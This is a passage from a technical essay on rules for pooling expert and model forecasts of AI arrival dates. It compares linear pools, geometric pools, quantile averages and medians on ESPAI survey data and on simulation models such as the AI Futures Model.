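| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best on every measure, though weighting by recency helped more than changing the rule. Part of the geometric mean's advantage may come from giving more extreme forecasts. In a later comparison on 899 questions, the analyst also *extremized* each pooled forecast, raising its odds to a power above 1 to push it away from 50%. With the power tuned in hindsight, the gap in log score between the two rules shrank from 0.022 to 0.005. Some of the advantage may not last, because Metaculus users as a group were markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterward.

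These results are little evidence about far tails. Metaculus then accepted forecasts only up to 99%, in steps of one percentage point, according to *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, and its lowest forecast was 1%. In effect, the site had already capped every forecast at odds of about 1 to 100. The evidence therefore supports a capped geometric pool for probabilities between 1% and 99%, but it can't show whether a forecaster who says one in a billion should lower the pooled forecast thirty times as far as one who says one in a thousand.

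In a newer test, however, averaging probabilities worked better. Peng and colleagues took forecasts by 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions, and combined them in pairs. Each pair excluded the best forecaster in its group, and the researchers checked whether the combined forecast could match that forecaster. With equal weights, the average of probabilities matched it for 6.2% of 1,121 pairs and the geometric mean of odds for 4.6%. With weights learned from earlier forecasts, the figures were 28.1% and 7.5%. The learned linear weights didn't have to add up to 1, so the linear rule could also scale all its forecasts up or down, which may explain some of its lead. The study scored forecasts by squared error, which is a weak test of the tails.

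### Atkinson's calculation for Epoch AI

Geometric pooling first appeared in published AI timelines in early 2023, when Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong results in forecasting contests, updated its AGI forecasts. The average of its members' probabilities was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The geometric mean of their odds gave 30%, 63% and 82%. The members' forecasts were close enough to each other, and far enough from 0% and 100%, that the choice of pooling rule made little difference.

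Atkinson then recombined the forecasts for a review of AI timelines by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The method was to fit a gamma curve to each member's forecast, as AI Impacts does, and then to take the geometric mean of the odds at each date. It gave 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. (Epoch AI's table has 60% for 2050.)

The chance that AGI arrives after 2100 fell from 18% with the members' own odds to 11% with the gamma fits. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds, so the drop comes from the fits. The members' average 10% date was 2026 and their average 90% date was 2164, but the pooled dates were 2024 and 2104. The members' average 90% date was more than 40 times as far off as their 10% date. A gamma curve through two points that far apart has its highest hazard on the first day, which probably accounts for the early 10% date.

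Epoch AI used both kinds of pool in the same review. It averaged the probabilities from five quantitative models, weighted by how likely its staff thought each model's assumptions were to be accurate. It pooled the odds from five judgment-based forecasts, weighted by how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. The second set of weights also reflects a judgment about which source is right, so the argument for averaging probabilities applies to those forecasts too. Averaging their probabilities would have given about 85% by 2100 instead of the published 88%.

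## Averaging years instead of probabilities

Linear and geometric pools combine the probabilities that people give for a fixed date. An analyst can also fix a probability and average the dates at which people's curves reach it. If one person's curve reaches 10% in 5 years and another's reaches 10% in 15 years, the combined curve reaches 10% in 10 years.

This is the *quantile average*:

Q(p) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(p)

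Here Qᵢ(p) is the time at which person i's curve reaches probability p, and the weights add up to 1. On a graph with years along the bottom, the linear pool averages the curves vertically, while quantile averaging does so horizontally. Statisticians also call quantile averaging Vincentization, a name that *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces to a 1912 paper by Vincent.

### Curves that keep their shape

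Suppose everyone's quantiles have the form mᵢ + sᵢ · q(p), where q(p) is the same function for everybody. People then differ only in where they place the curve (m) and how far they stretch it (s). Their quantile average is

Q(p) = Σ wᵢmᵢ + (Σ wᵢsᵢ) · q(p)

which is a curve of the same shape, with the average location and the average stretch. For example, the two normal curves that Taylor and Meng use, whose linear pool has two humps, average to a single normal curve with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation as each of them, 0.1.

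Experts A and B have constant hazards with medians of 10 and 60 years, so their curves differ only in time scale. A's curve reaches probability p after 10 · log₂(1/(1 − p)) years and B's after 60 · log₂(1/(1 − p)) years. Averaging these times gives 35 · log₂(1/(1 − p)), another constant-hazard curve with a median of 35 years. It gives a 3.9% chance of arrival within 2 years and a 1.9% chance of a wait beyond 200 years.

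The linear pool of A and B has a median of 21.7 years, but its mean is 50.5 years, the same as the quantile average's. The mean waiting time is the area under Q(p) between p = 0 and p = 1, so averaging the quantiles also averages the means. In the linear pool, a good chance of early arrival offsets a long late tail. The quantile average has a thinner late tail, so more of its probability falls in the middle decades.

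An average of dates depends most on the latest date, at both ends of the curve. Suppose A and B have equal weights. If their average date for some probability is year 2, B's date for that probability can't be later than year 4. The combined chance of arrival within 2 years therefore can't exceed B's chance of arrival within 4 years, which is 4.5%, however confident A is in an early arrival. Similarly, the combined chance of a wait beyond 200 years is at least B's chance of a wait beyond 400 years, which is 1%.

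*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) describes the same effect in terms of density. At each probability, the density of the quantile average is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities, which is weighted heavily towards the smallest. On the day of the survey, A's density is 0.069 a year and B's is 0.012. Their ordinary average is 0.040 and their harmonic mean is 0.020, so the quantile average gives about half the linear pool's chance of a very early arrival.

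### Averaging the logarithms of years

People's errors about dates probably grow with the dates. Someone who types 20 years might as easily have typed 15 or 25, and someone who types 200 might as easily have typed 150 or 250. That is a reason to average the logarithms:

ln Q(p) = Σ wᵢ ln Qᵢ(p)

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the waiting times. The median for A and B becomes √(10 × 60) = 24.5 years, with a 5.5% chance of arrival within 2 years and a 0.35% chance of a wait of more than 200 years.

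For Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic curves, the logarithm of the waiting time has the form α + σW, where W has a fixed distribution within each family. Averaging log-years averages α and σ, so combining curves from one of these families gives another curve in that family, even if their shapes differ. This doesn't hold for gamma curves with different shape parameters.

The result depends on the scale the analyst chooses, unlike that of the linear pool or either geometric pool. The geometric mean also depends on the date from which the waits are counted. If A and B counted from three years before the survey, their medians would be 13 and 63 years, with a geometric mean of 28.6. That is 25.6 years after the survey, compared with 24.5 when the waits are counted from the survey itself. The arithmetic mean is 35 years after the survey either way.

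| Forecast | Median | Within 2 years | Beyond 200 years | 99% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 years | 12.9% | about 1 in a million | year 66 |
| Expert B | 60 years | 2.3% | 9.9% | year 399 |
| Linear pool | 21.7 years | 7.6% | 5.0% | year 339 |
| Geometric pool of odds | 21.7 years | 5.6% | 0.03% | year 117 |
| Geometric pool of densities | 17.1 years | 7.8% | 0.03% | year 114 |
| Average of years | 35 years | 3.9% | 1.9% | year 233 |
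| Average of log-years | 24.5 years | 5.5% | 0.35% | year 163 |

The five rules differ by a factor of two on the chance of arrival within 2 years and by a factor of more than 100 on the chance of a wait longer than 200 years.

With a large panel, the average of years gives a lone dissenter much less influence over the late tail than the linear pool does. If 99 people share A's view and one shares B's, the average of years has a median of 10.5 years and gives about a 1 in 540,000 chance of a wait beyond 200 years, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the linear pool.

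### Tests on economists and expert panels

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler made the best-known case for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). They showed that the quantile average always has the same mean as the linear pool and a lower variance. For A and B, the standard deviation falls from 72 years to 50. They then compared the two rules on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for ranges of US growth and inflation. The quantile average was more accurate both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. One would expect a narrower forecast to help only in the first case, but they suggest that the shape of the quantile average can make up for its narrowness.

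Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with data up to the end of 2023 and added a similar survey by the European Central Bank. The quantile average scored 1.4% better than the linear pool on US inflation but 0.2% worse on US growth. On the European series, it scored 1.3% worse for growth, 1.6% worse for inflation and 2.9% worse for unemployment. The two rules therefore look about equal on these surveys, at least by a score that gives the tails little influence.

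Cooke tested quantile averaging on the 49 expert panels that he and his colleagues had used to test performance weights, and compared it with both of their linear pools.

| | Linear pool, performance weights | Linear pool, equal weights | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average informativeness | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Average statistical accuracy | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Panels where a test rejects its accuracy at the 5% level | 3 | 2 | 28 |
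| Panels where a test rejects its accuracy at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The quantile average was the most informative, but the true answers fell outside its ranges far too often. A rejection at the 0.1% level means that an accurate forecaster would do this badly in fewer than one in a thousand panels. The performance weights had an advantage because Cooke set them on the same questions he used for the test. The equal weights had no such advantage and still did far better than the quantile average.

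The quantile average also gave worse central estimates. Its median is the average of the experts' medians, and its geometric mean error was 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the equally weighted linear pool. The arithmetic mean error was about 1,500 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the linear pool. A gap that large suggests that in a few cases one expert's huge estimate greatly raised the average.

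### Disagreement as noise or as information

Both results can be true because the better rule depends on why the experts disagree and how well they judge their own uncertainty. The two normal curves with means of −0.15 and 0.15 illustrate this. The table gives the chance that each combined forecast's 90% range contains the true value.

| Where the truth comes from | Linear pool | Quantile average |
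|---|---|---|
| One expert's curve is right, with equal chances for each | 90% | 56% |
| The right curve is centred midway, and is as wide as the experts think | 99.5% | 90% |
| The right curve is centred midway, but is twice as wide as the experts think | 84% | 59% |

In the first row, the quantile average puts most of its probability between two places where the truth might be. In the second, the experts have made opposite errors, which cancel when the analyst averages the dates, while the linear pool includes them as if they were uncertainty. In the third, the linear pool is closer only because its extra width happens to offset the experts' overconfidence.

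The variance of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' means are. If the two means were −10 and 10 instead, the quantile average would still have a standard deviation of 0.1, but it would be centred on 0, which both experts consider practically impossible.

Cooke's panels mostly resemble the first and third rows. Most of the experts failed the accuracy test, and their ranges often didn't overlap. The economists are overconfident two to four quarters ahead, with errors two to four times as large as they expect, but too cautious less than three months ahead, according to research described in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). A survey about the current calendar year covers both horizons, which may be why neither rule is consistently better. The quantile average does better when forecasts are biased, at least when the biases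 run in different directions. *Forecast combinations* cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases.

An analyst can't tell which case applies from the experts' answers. Cooke compares two panels whose experts gave similarly narrow ranges, many of which didn't overlap. The quantile average scored 0.45 for statistical accuracy on one panel and about 2 in 10 billion on the other. The scores differed because of where the true values fell. Neither the number of experts nor the number of questions predicted such failures well.

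In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) discuss how to combine forecasts that nobody can check in time. AI timelines have the same problem. They advise choosing the method based on a hypothesis about why the forecasts disagree, using the linear pool if the disagreement reflects different possible futures and the quantile average if it is more like sampling error.

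They tested this by simulating an epidemic among 1,000 people. Four models, two of which assumed that immunity fades, predicted the number of cases in a year. The predictions were 500 to 1,000 cases, or 1,500 to 2,000 if immunity fades and the disease persists. The linear pool kept both ranges, while the quantile average placed its second hump between 1,000 and 1,500. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. Fading immunity had little effect on the peak number of cases, so the models' predictions of the peak differed mainly because they assumed different rates of spread. The quantile average scored better on 54% of the simulated peaks, and on 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates.

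AI surveys contain both kinds of disagreement. The 17-year gap between the HLMI medians in ESPAI's two question formats is noise, since the format of a question can't affect when HLMI arrives. But someone who expects larger versions of current systems to be enough and someone who expects the field to need several discoveries are predicting different futures. Howerton and colleagues note that forecasts may fall into groups, with one rule needed within groups and another between them. For AI, that would mean averaging log-years among people who share a picture of how progress works, then averaging probabilities across the pictures. ESPAI doesn't sort its respondents this way, and an analyst who has to use one rule for everybody has more reason to use the linear pool. If HLMI might arrive as A expects or as B expects, the chance of arrival within 2 years is 7.6%. The quantile average would roughly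 halve that chance, so a government relying on it would prepare for about half the risk.

Taylor and Meng offer a compromise, *angular combining*, which averages the curves along a slanted line between the vertical and the horizontal. In their tests, it did particularly well in the tails. The best angle varied widely between series, and they chose it using past outcomes. Without past outcomes, they suggest 45°, but the effect of a given angle depends on how the analyst scales the time axis, and a few very late forecasts can stretch that axis enormously.

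Cooke accepts quantile averaging for a different task, interpolating between forecasts of related quantities. If experts estimate how widely a pollutant spreads 10 km and 20 km downwind, averaging the quantiles gives a reasonable estimate for 15 km. The linear pool could show more uncertainty at 15 km than the experts have at 20 km. In a timeline survey, the corresponding task would be to estimate a person's 2023 forecast from the ones they gave in 2022 and 2024.

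### Why mean years fail for AI surveys

Dates have no upper limit, so one very late answer can determine an average of dates. Adamczewski lists the mean and median answers to ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions in 2023:

| | Median answer | 85th percentile | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 5 years | 20 years | 41 years |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 years | 50 years | 1,310 years |
| HLMI, 90% | 50 years | 100 years | 457,000 years |
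| FAOL, 10% | 40 years | 100 years | 508,000 years |
| FAOL, 50% | 70 years | 200 years | 784,000 years |
| FAOL, 90% | 100 years | 500 years | 1,010,000 years |

The last four means come almost entirely from the few people who answered "never", which the survey team coded as 100,000,000 years. About 390 people answered the fixed-probabilities question about FAOL, so each "never" adds roughly 260,000 years to the mean. If "never" were coded as 10,000 years, each would add about 26 years. The coding hardly affects the linear pool.

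Leaving out the "never" answers wouldn't solve the problem. Nobody typed "never" for the 50% chance of HLMI, yet the mean answer is 65 times the median. A single answer of a million years would account for most of the gap.

A curve that levels off below 100% causes more trouble. If one person gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever arriving, their curve has no year for any higher probability, so the quantile average can't rise above 80% either. A single respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible would keep the combined forecast at zero for every year.

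Averaging log-years reduces the effect of large numbers. In a group of 390, changing one answer from 100 years to a "never" coded as 100,000,000 years would raise the group's average by only about 4%. But Adamczewski rejected this method too, because he found that it has numerical and conceptual problems like those of the geometric mean of odds. For example, roughly 15% of the fixed-years group gave FAOL no chance within 50 years, and their fitted medians could as easily be 20,000 years as 200. That hundredfold difference doubles the group's average.

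### The pointwise median

Adamczewski found that he could combine years only by taking the median. The median works with answers of "never" because they count as later than every date, and the value used to code them doesn't matter unless about half the group gives that answer.

The *pointwise median* takes the median probability at each date. Taking the median year at each probability gives the same curve. If the median probability among 101 people for year 30 is at least 40%, then at least 51 of them give 40% or more by year 30. Their curves reach 40% in year 30 or earlier, so the median date for 40% is also year 30 or earlier. The argument also works in reverse, so the two curves are identical. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem and asked readers for a proof. Taylor and Meng prove it for any odd number of curves, and show that a median along a slanted line gives the same result.

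With an even number of forecasts, the median is usually the average of the two middle values, so it again matters whether we average probabilities or years. For A and B alone, the median of the probabilities is the linear pool, which reaches 50% at 21.7 years, and the median of the years is the quantile average, which reaches 50% at 35 years. In a large survey, the two middle curves usually lie close together, so the difference is tiny.

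Using the median also reduces the need to fit curves. An analyst can take the median year at 10%, 50% and 90% directly from the fixed-probabilities answers, and needs fitted curves only for other probabilities or for including people who answered the fixed-years question.

Hora and colleagues found in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) that if experts are independent and well calibrated, the median of their forecasts is better calibrated than the average of their probabilities (the linear pool). The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' forecasts of US deaths, switched from a quantile average to a median in July 2020. In Taylor and Meng's tests on 52 series of those forecasts, the median did 1.9% better than the linear pool on average, and the quantile average did 5.0% worse. The quantile average did better for the total number of US deaths and at the highest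 quantiles.

The median is a poor summary when opinion splits into two camps. Suppose 51 people hold A's view and 50 hold B's. The median curve is then A's, with a 12.9% chance of arrival within 2 years and a one-in-a-million chance of arrival taking more than 200 years. If one person switches from A to B, the median curve becomes B's and those chances change to 2.3% and 9.9%, while the linear pool hardly moves.

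Opinion about FAOL splits in this way. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that people's fitted curves give for various years. For 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Few people hold views in between, so the median rises steeply from the lower cluster to the upper one as the majority changes. This steep rise comes from polarization, though it looks like confidence about the date. The HLMI forecasts never split so sharply.

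Adamczewski therefore draws a shaded band around his median curve, covering the middle half of respondents' probabilities at each date. With the HLMI and FAOL answers combined, the band for 2103 runs from 25% to 100%. The band shows the disagreement, but a planner who needs a single probability for an expected-loss calculation still has only the median.

### The median of the fitted parameters

Zhang and colleagues combined the forecasts in their 2019 survey in a fourth way. They took the median of the respondents' fitted gamma shapes and, separately, the median of their scales, and used the gamma curve with those two values as the group's forecast. They had planned to average the probabilities but switched because earlier research suggested that median parameters give more accurate forecasts, and because the method is simple and resists outliers.

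The resulting curve is steep because it leaves out the disagreement between people. Suppose five people have constant-hazard curves with medians of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years. These are gamma curves with a shape of 1, so taking the median of each parameter gives the middle person's curve.

| | Median parameters | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% date | 20 years | 18 years |
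| 90% date | 66 years | 119 years |
| Beyond 200 years | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The pointwise median would also give the middle person's curve here. The two methods give different results when people's shapes differ, because the median shape and the median scale can come from different people. For example, three people might have shapes of 1, 2 and 5 with scales of 10, 40 and 20 years. Their medians are about 7, 67 and 93 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 20 years, which together give a median of 34 years, half the middle person's 67.

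The method also makes the combined forecast depend more heavily on the fitted family. An average of many gamma curves can have a much heavier late tail than a typical curve among them, but Zhang and colleagues' combined forecast is a single gamma curve, so its late tail is always roughly exponential. The 50% date doesn't show this. Zhang and colleagues found that median parameters and averaged probabilities gave very close 50% dates. In the five-person example, the two 50% dates differ by only two years, while the chances of a wait beyond 200 years differ about fortyfold.

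## How much these choices have moved published AI forecasts

The fortyfold gap in the last example came from five invented people. For real respondents, the best evidence is Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI data, which gives the years when the combined forecast reaches 20%, 50% and 80% under the old method and his preferred one.

| Question | Fitted curve | Combining rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
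|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged | Flexible | Pointwise median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows follow the published method. Grace and colleagues give a FAOL median of 2116, not 2110. Adamczewski wrote new code for the analysis, so the six-year difference probably comes from details of the calculation.

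His preferred forecast puts the 50% date 26 years later than the HLMI forecast and 37 years earlier than the FAOL forecast. Its 80% date is nearly the same as the HLMI forecast's but 740 years earlier than the FAOL forecast's.

### Merging the questions and taking the median

Adamczewski changed the curve family, the combining rule and the question at once. He considers the numerical effect of the curve family minimal, so nearly all of the shift comes from the other two changes. To merge the questions, he pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that each question had equal weight.

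The published years are enough to separate the two effects. The linear pool gives HLMI an 80% chance and FAOL a 50% chance by 2110, so linearly pooling both groups with equal weight would give 65%. By 2047, the linear pool gives HLMI a 50% chance. FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051, so its chance by 2047 is between those values, and the combined figure would be between 30% and 35%.

| Forecast | By 2047 | By 2110 |
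|---|---|---|
| HLMI, linear pool | 50% | 80% |
| FAOL, linear pool | 10–20% | 50% |
| Both merged, linear pool | 30–35% | 65% |
| Both merged, pointwise median | just under 20% | over 80% |

Merging the questions lowers the probability at both dates. Switching to the median lowers it further in 2047 but raises it in 2110. The two changes roughly cancel in 2110, so the similar 80% dates in the first table (2110 and 2103) are a coincidence.

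The median curve rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for the HLMI pool and 792 for the FAOL pool. It therefore appears to show less uncertainty than either question's pool, although it combines two groups whose medians are more than sixty years apart. Adamczewski's shaded band shows how widely respondents disagree, with the middle half of their probabilities for 2048 running from 1% to 60%.

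He argues for merging partly because articles tend to report only the earlier date. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 results, seven reported an HLMI or FAOL date. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A single merged figure would prevent this selective reporting. But merging makes sense only if the two questions describe the same event and the answers differ because of wording. If some respondents think that automating every occupation really is harder than reaching HLMI, the merged curve doesn't forecast any definite event.

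The FAOL pool's 80% date of 2843 shouldn't be taken literally. It is 820 years after the survey, but the fixed-years question only went out to 50 years. Respondents to that question gave FAOL a 25% chance by then on average, so three quarters of their probability lies later. According to Adamczewski, most of the fitted curves are near 100% by 2500, but a large minority of low curves pull the average down. Many of those low curves come from people who entered small probabilities or zeros, so the dates when the curves rise are largely arbitrary.

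In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They combined the 289 forecasts in three ways, which gave curves of different steepness but all put the 50% date close to 2060. When they applied median parameters to the 2016 ESPAI data, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2058. The rules agree near the 50% date and differ in the tails, so a reader who compares only 50% dates will conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters.

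### Why the curve family hardly moved the pool

Adamczewski replaced the gamma with Weibull, generalised gamma and flexible curves, and fitted the conventional families using log loss as well as squared error. None of these changes had a dramatic effect on the combined curve. That is surprising, because the choice of family can change one person's tail probabilities by a factor of ten or more. He suggests that most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

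This is partly because the linear pool averages respondents' answers. On average, the fixed-years respondents put the probability of HLMI at 18.3% within 10 years, 34.7% within 20 and 54.6% within 40. Any set of curves that fits their answers well must average nearly the same probabilities at those dates. A straight line between the last two averages crosses 50% after about 35 years. The published figure for this group, calculated with gamma curves, is 34 years, so the choice of formula had almost no effect on it.

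Disagreement between people explains much of the rest. For HLMI within 10 years, the 15th percentile of the answers was 0% and the 85th percentile was 50%. The pooled curve rises gradually because different people's curves rise at different times, and it would do so even if every person's curve jumped from 0% to 100% on a single date. The exact shape of each person's curve therefore matters much less than when it rises.

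A panel of three shows both effects. Suppose one person gives the 15th-percentile answers to the fixed-years question about HLMI (0%, 4% and 10%), another gives the medians (10%, 30% and 50%), and a third gives the 85th-percentile answers (50%, 75% and 95%). The table pools Weibull curves and then lognormal curves, each fitted exactly to two of the person's answers. (For the first person these are the 20-year and 40-year answers, because neither family can match 0%. For the others they are the 10-year and 40-year answers.)

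| Years after the survey | Average answer in the survey | Pool of three Weibulls | Pool of three lognormals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not asked | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | not asked | 8.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| 20 | 34.7% | 34.7% | 36.5% |
| 40 | 54.6% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| 100 | not asked | 74% | 68% |
| 300 | not asked | 94% | 83% |

Even with three people, the pools come close to the survey's averages. The Weibull and lognormal pools differ by less than two percentage points between years 10 and 40, and their 50% dates are about a year apart. Outside that range, the choice of family matters more. The Weibull pool gives four times the lognormal pool's chance of HLMI within 2 years, and it gives a 6% chance of a wait beyond 300 years, compared with 17% for the lognormal pool.

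### What the reanalysis leaves open

Adamczewski's comparison is good evidence about the middle of the ESPAI curves. It is much weaker evidence about the tails, for several reasons.

He compared the combined curves on plots with an ordinary probability scale. In the three-person example, the fourfold gap at year 2 would take up about 3% of the height of such a plot, so a reader would hardly notice it. Yet a gap that size could determine whether a government prepares.

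The families he names (the gamma, Weibull and generalised gamma) also all have early tails that shrink as a power of time, so swapping one for another is only a mild test of how much the choice of distribution matters. The alternatives he mentions don't include the lognormal, whose early tail shrinks much faster, or any curve with a ceiling below 100%, which would change the late tail most.

Adamczewski's finding applies to the linear pool and the median. It doesn't justify ignoring the distribution family when combining forecasts with the geometric pool of odds, which is far more sensitive to individual early tails.

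### The 10% chance by 2027

The most quoted early-tail figure from ESPAI is the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, only four years after the survey.

The summary statistics that Adamczewski lists put only loose limits on the figure. In the fixed-years half, the average for year 4 could be anywhere from 0% to 18.3%, which was the average answer for year 10. In the fixed-probabilities half, at least 15% of people gave a 10% date of 2 years or less, so the average for year 4 is at least 1.5%. At least half gave a 10% date of 5 years or more, and at least 85% gave a 50% date of 7 years or more, so the average is at most about 38%. Combining the halves puts the average chance of HLMI by 2027 between about 1% and 28%. The individual answers would narrow this range, but for most respondents the figure would still have to come from the curves.

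The choice of family would probably move the forecast date by a year or two. The pool of three Weibulls reaches a 10% probability after about 4.5 years, and the pool of three lognormals after about 5.8. That is a small change for a headline date, but the choice matters more for the probability by a fixed year. By year 4, that probability is 8.9% with the Weibulls and 5.2% with the lognormals.

The 10% date depended less on the formula in earlier surveys. In the 2016 survey, the 10% date for HLMI was 2025, nine years away and close to the first date in the question. In the 2022 survey it was 2029, seven years away. As respondents have come to expect HLMI sooner, the 10% date has moved into a range that the fixed-years question doesn't cover. Adding a 2-year or 5-year date to the question would fix this. Until then, the average answer for year 10 is a sounder early figure to quote because it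 doesn't depend on a fitted curve. On average, fixed-years respondents gave HLMI an 18% chance by 2033.

### The effect of the question

Changes in the wording and format of the questions have moved the headline dates far more than changes in the curve family.

| Comparison | 50% date |
|---|---|
| FAOL instead of HLMI, 2023 | 2116 instead of 2047 |
| Fixed years instead of fixed probabilities, HLMI, 2023 | 34 years away instead of 17 |
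| The 2023 survey instead of the 2022 survey, HLMI | 2047 instead of 2060 |
| Respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia instead of elsewhere, HLMI, 2023 | 11 years earlier |
| Median parameters instead of the linear pool, HLMI, 2016 | 2058 instead of 2061 |
| Flexible curves instead of gammas, 2023 | hardly any change |

Asking the same question in the other format moves the HLMI date by 17 years. That is a larger shift than the one between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the date moved 13 years earlier during a period of rapid AI progress that included ChatGPT's release.

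Other surveys show the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities format made forecasts about 43% shorter. They report 57%, but that figure comes from a coefficient of −0.57 in a regression that predicts the logarithm of the number of years, which means forecasts in that format were e^(−0.57), or 0.57, times as long. ESPAI's 17 and 34 years differ by a slightly larger factor, 2 compared with about 1.8.

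The gap is even wider for some occupations. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, that forecast would have been later than about 85% of responses.

The question format also affects the early tail. The median fixed-probabilities respondent gives a 10% chance of HLMI after 5 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gives a 10% chance after 10 years. That five-year gap is several times the difference between the Weibull and lognormal pools.

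AI Impacts keeps every version of its questions for this reason and reports how much the answers depend on the format. Pooling the formats hides this dependence but doesn't remove it. Adamczewski mentions the view that results like these show expert opinion to be unstable, or even undefined, and this view has some merit. If a respondent's 50% date can be twice as far away under one question format as under another, they probably don't have a settled view about the chance of HLMI within two years that a better curve could recover.

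Grace and colleagues made one estimate that used neither format. They asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the way to human-level performance it had come in that time. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, close to the 17 years from the fixed-probabilities format. Most respondents said progress had sped up during their careers, which would make the 19 years too long. But the estimate is for single areas of research, and nobody knows how many of them must reach human level before machines can do every task.

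### Simulation models

Other forecasts come from models of AI progress instead of surveys. Modellers write equations for how research effort and computing power improve AI systems, choose a probability distribution for each uncertain number, and run the model many times with values drawn from those distributions. The dates from all the runs form the forecast. Its tails depend on the shapes of the chosen distributions, much as the tails of a survey forecast depend on the family of distributions fitted to the answers.

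METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has published a small model of this kind. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". One of them, v, sets how much software must improve for AI to take over more research tasks. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks requires software to improve by a factor of e^(1/v), and METR puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2.

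Going from 50% to 73% raises the log odds by 1, and going from 50% to 99% raises them by 4.6. If software improved fivefold every year, the rate METR estimated for January 2026, and nothing else changed, going from 50% to 99% would take 4.3 years at one end of the range for 1/v and 12 years at the other. The full model allows the pace to change, but the example shows how much the forecast can depend on the guess for 1/v. The guesses come partly from other timeline models, so agreement between this model and those is weak evidence that any of them is right.

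The *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, is a larger simulation from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had. Most of the shift came from a new treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, rather than from new evidence. The structure of the model moved this forecast, as the combining rule moved ESPAI's.

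The group's members then adjust the tails by hand. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, and raised his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. His final 10% date is mid-2027, so his 10%, 50% and 90% dates are about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years after the post.

No standard two-parameter curve describes this forecast. A lognormal through the 10% and 90% dates has a median of 9.4 years, and a Weibull through them has a median of 14. Lifland's late tail is much longer than his early dates would suggest. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributes the long tail partly to the shape of the distribution and partly to an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff in later years. The second reason is a better basis for a tail than a formula chosen for convenience, because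 it is a claim about the world that people can dispute.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

### The 2026 version and its tails

The next AI Futures Project update, for the second quarter of 2026, added two new ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. The original method extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. The new ones extrapolate AI company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each team member weights the three methods, and the model combines the results in a linear pool, so the method that gives the longest waits controls the late tail.

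The update includes a version of the uplift method simple enough to work through by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the current speedup is only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 19 takes 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months.

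Suppose a modeller keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers but gives the doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 10 months. The wait then has an 80% range of about 11 to 42 months. If the doubling time is lognormal, the chance of arrival within 6 months is 1.0% and the chance of a wait beyond 6 years is 1.2%. If it is Weibull, the chances are 2.9% and 0.06%. The lognormal therefore makes a wait beyond 6 years 20 times as likely. In ESPAI, disagreement among respondents blurred the difference between distributions, but this forecast comes from a single modeller.

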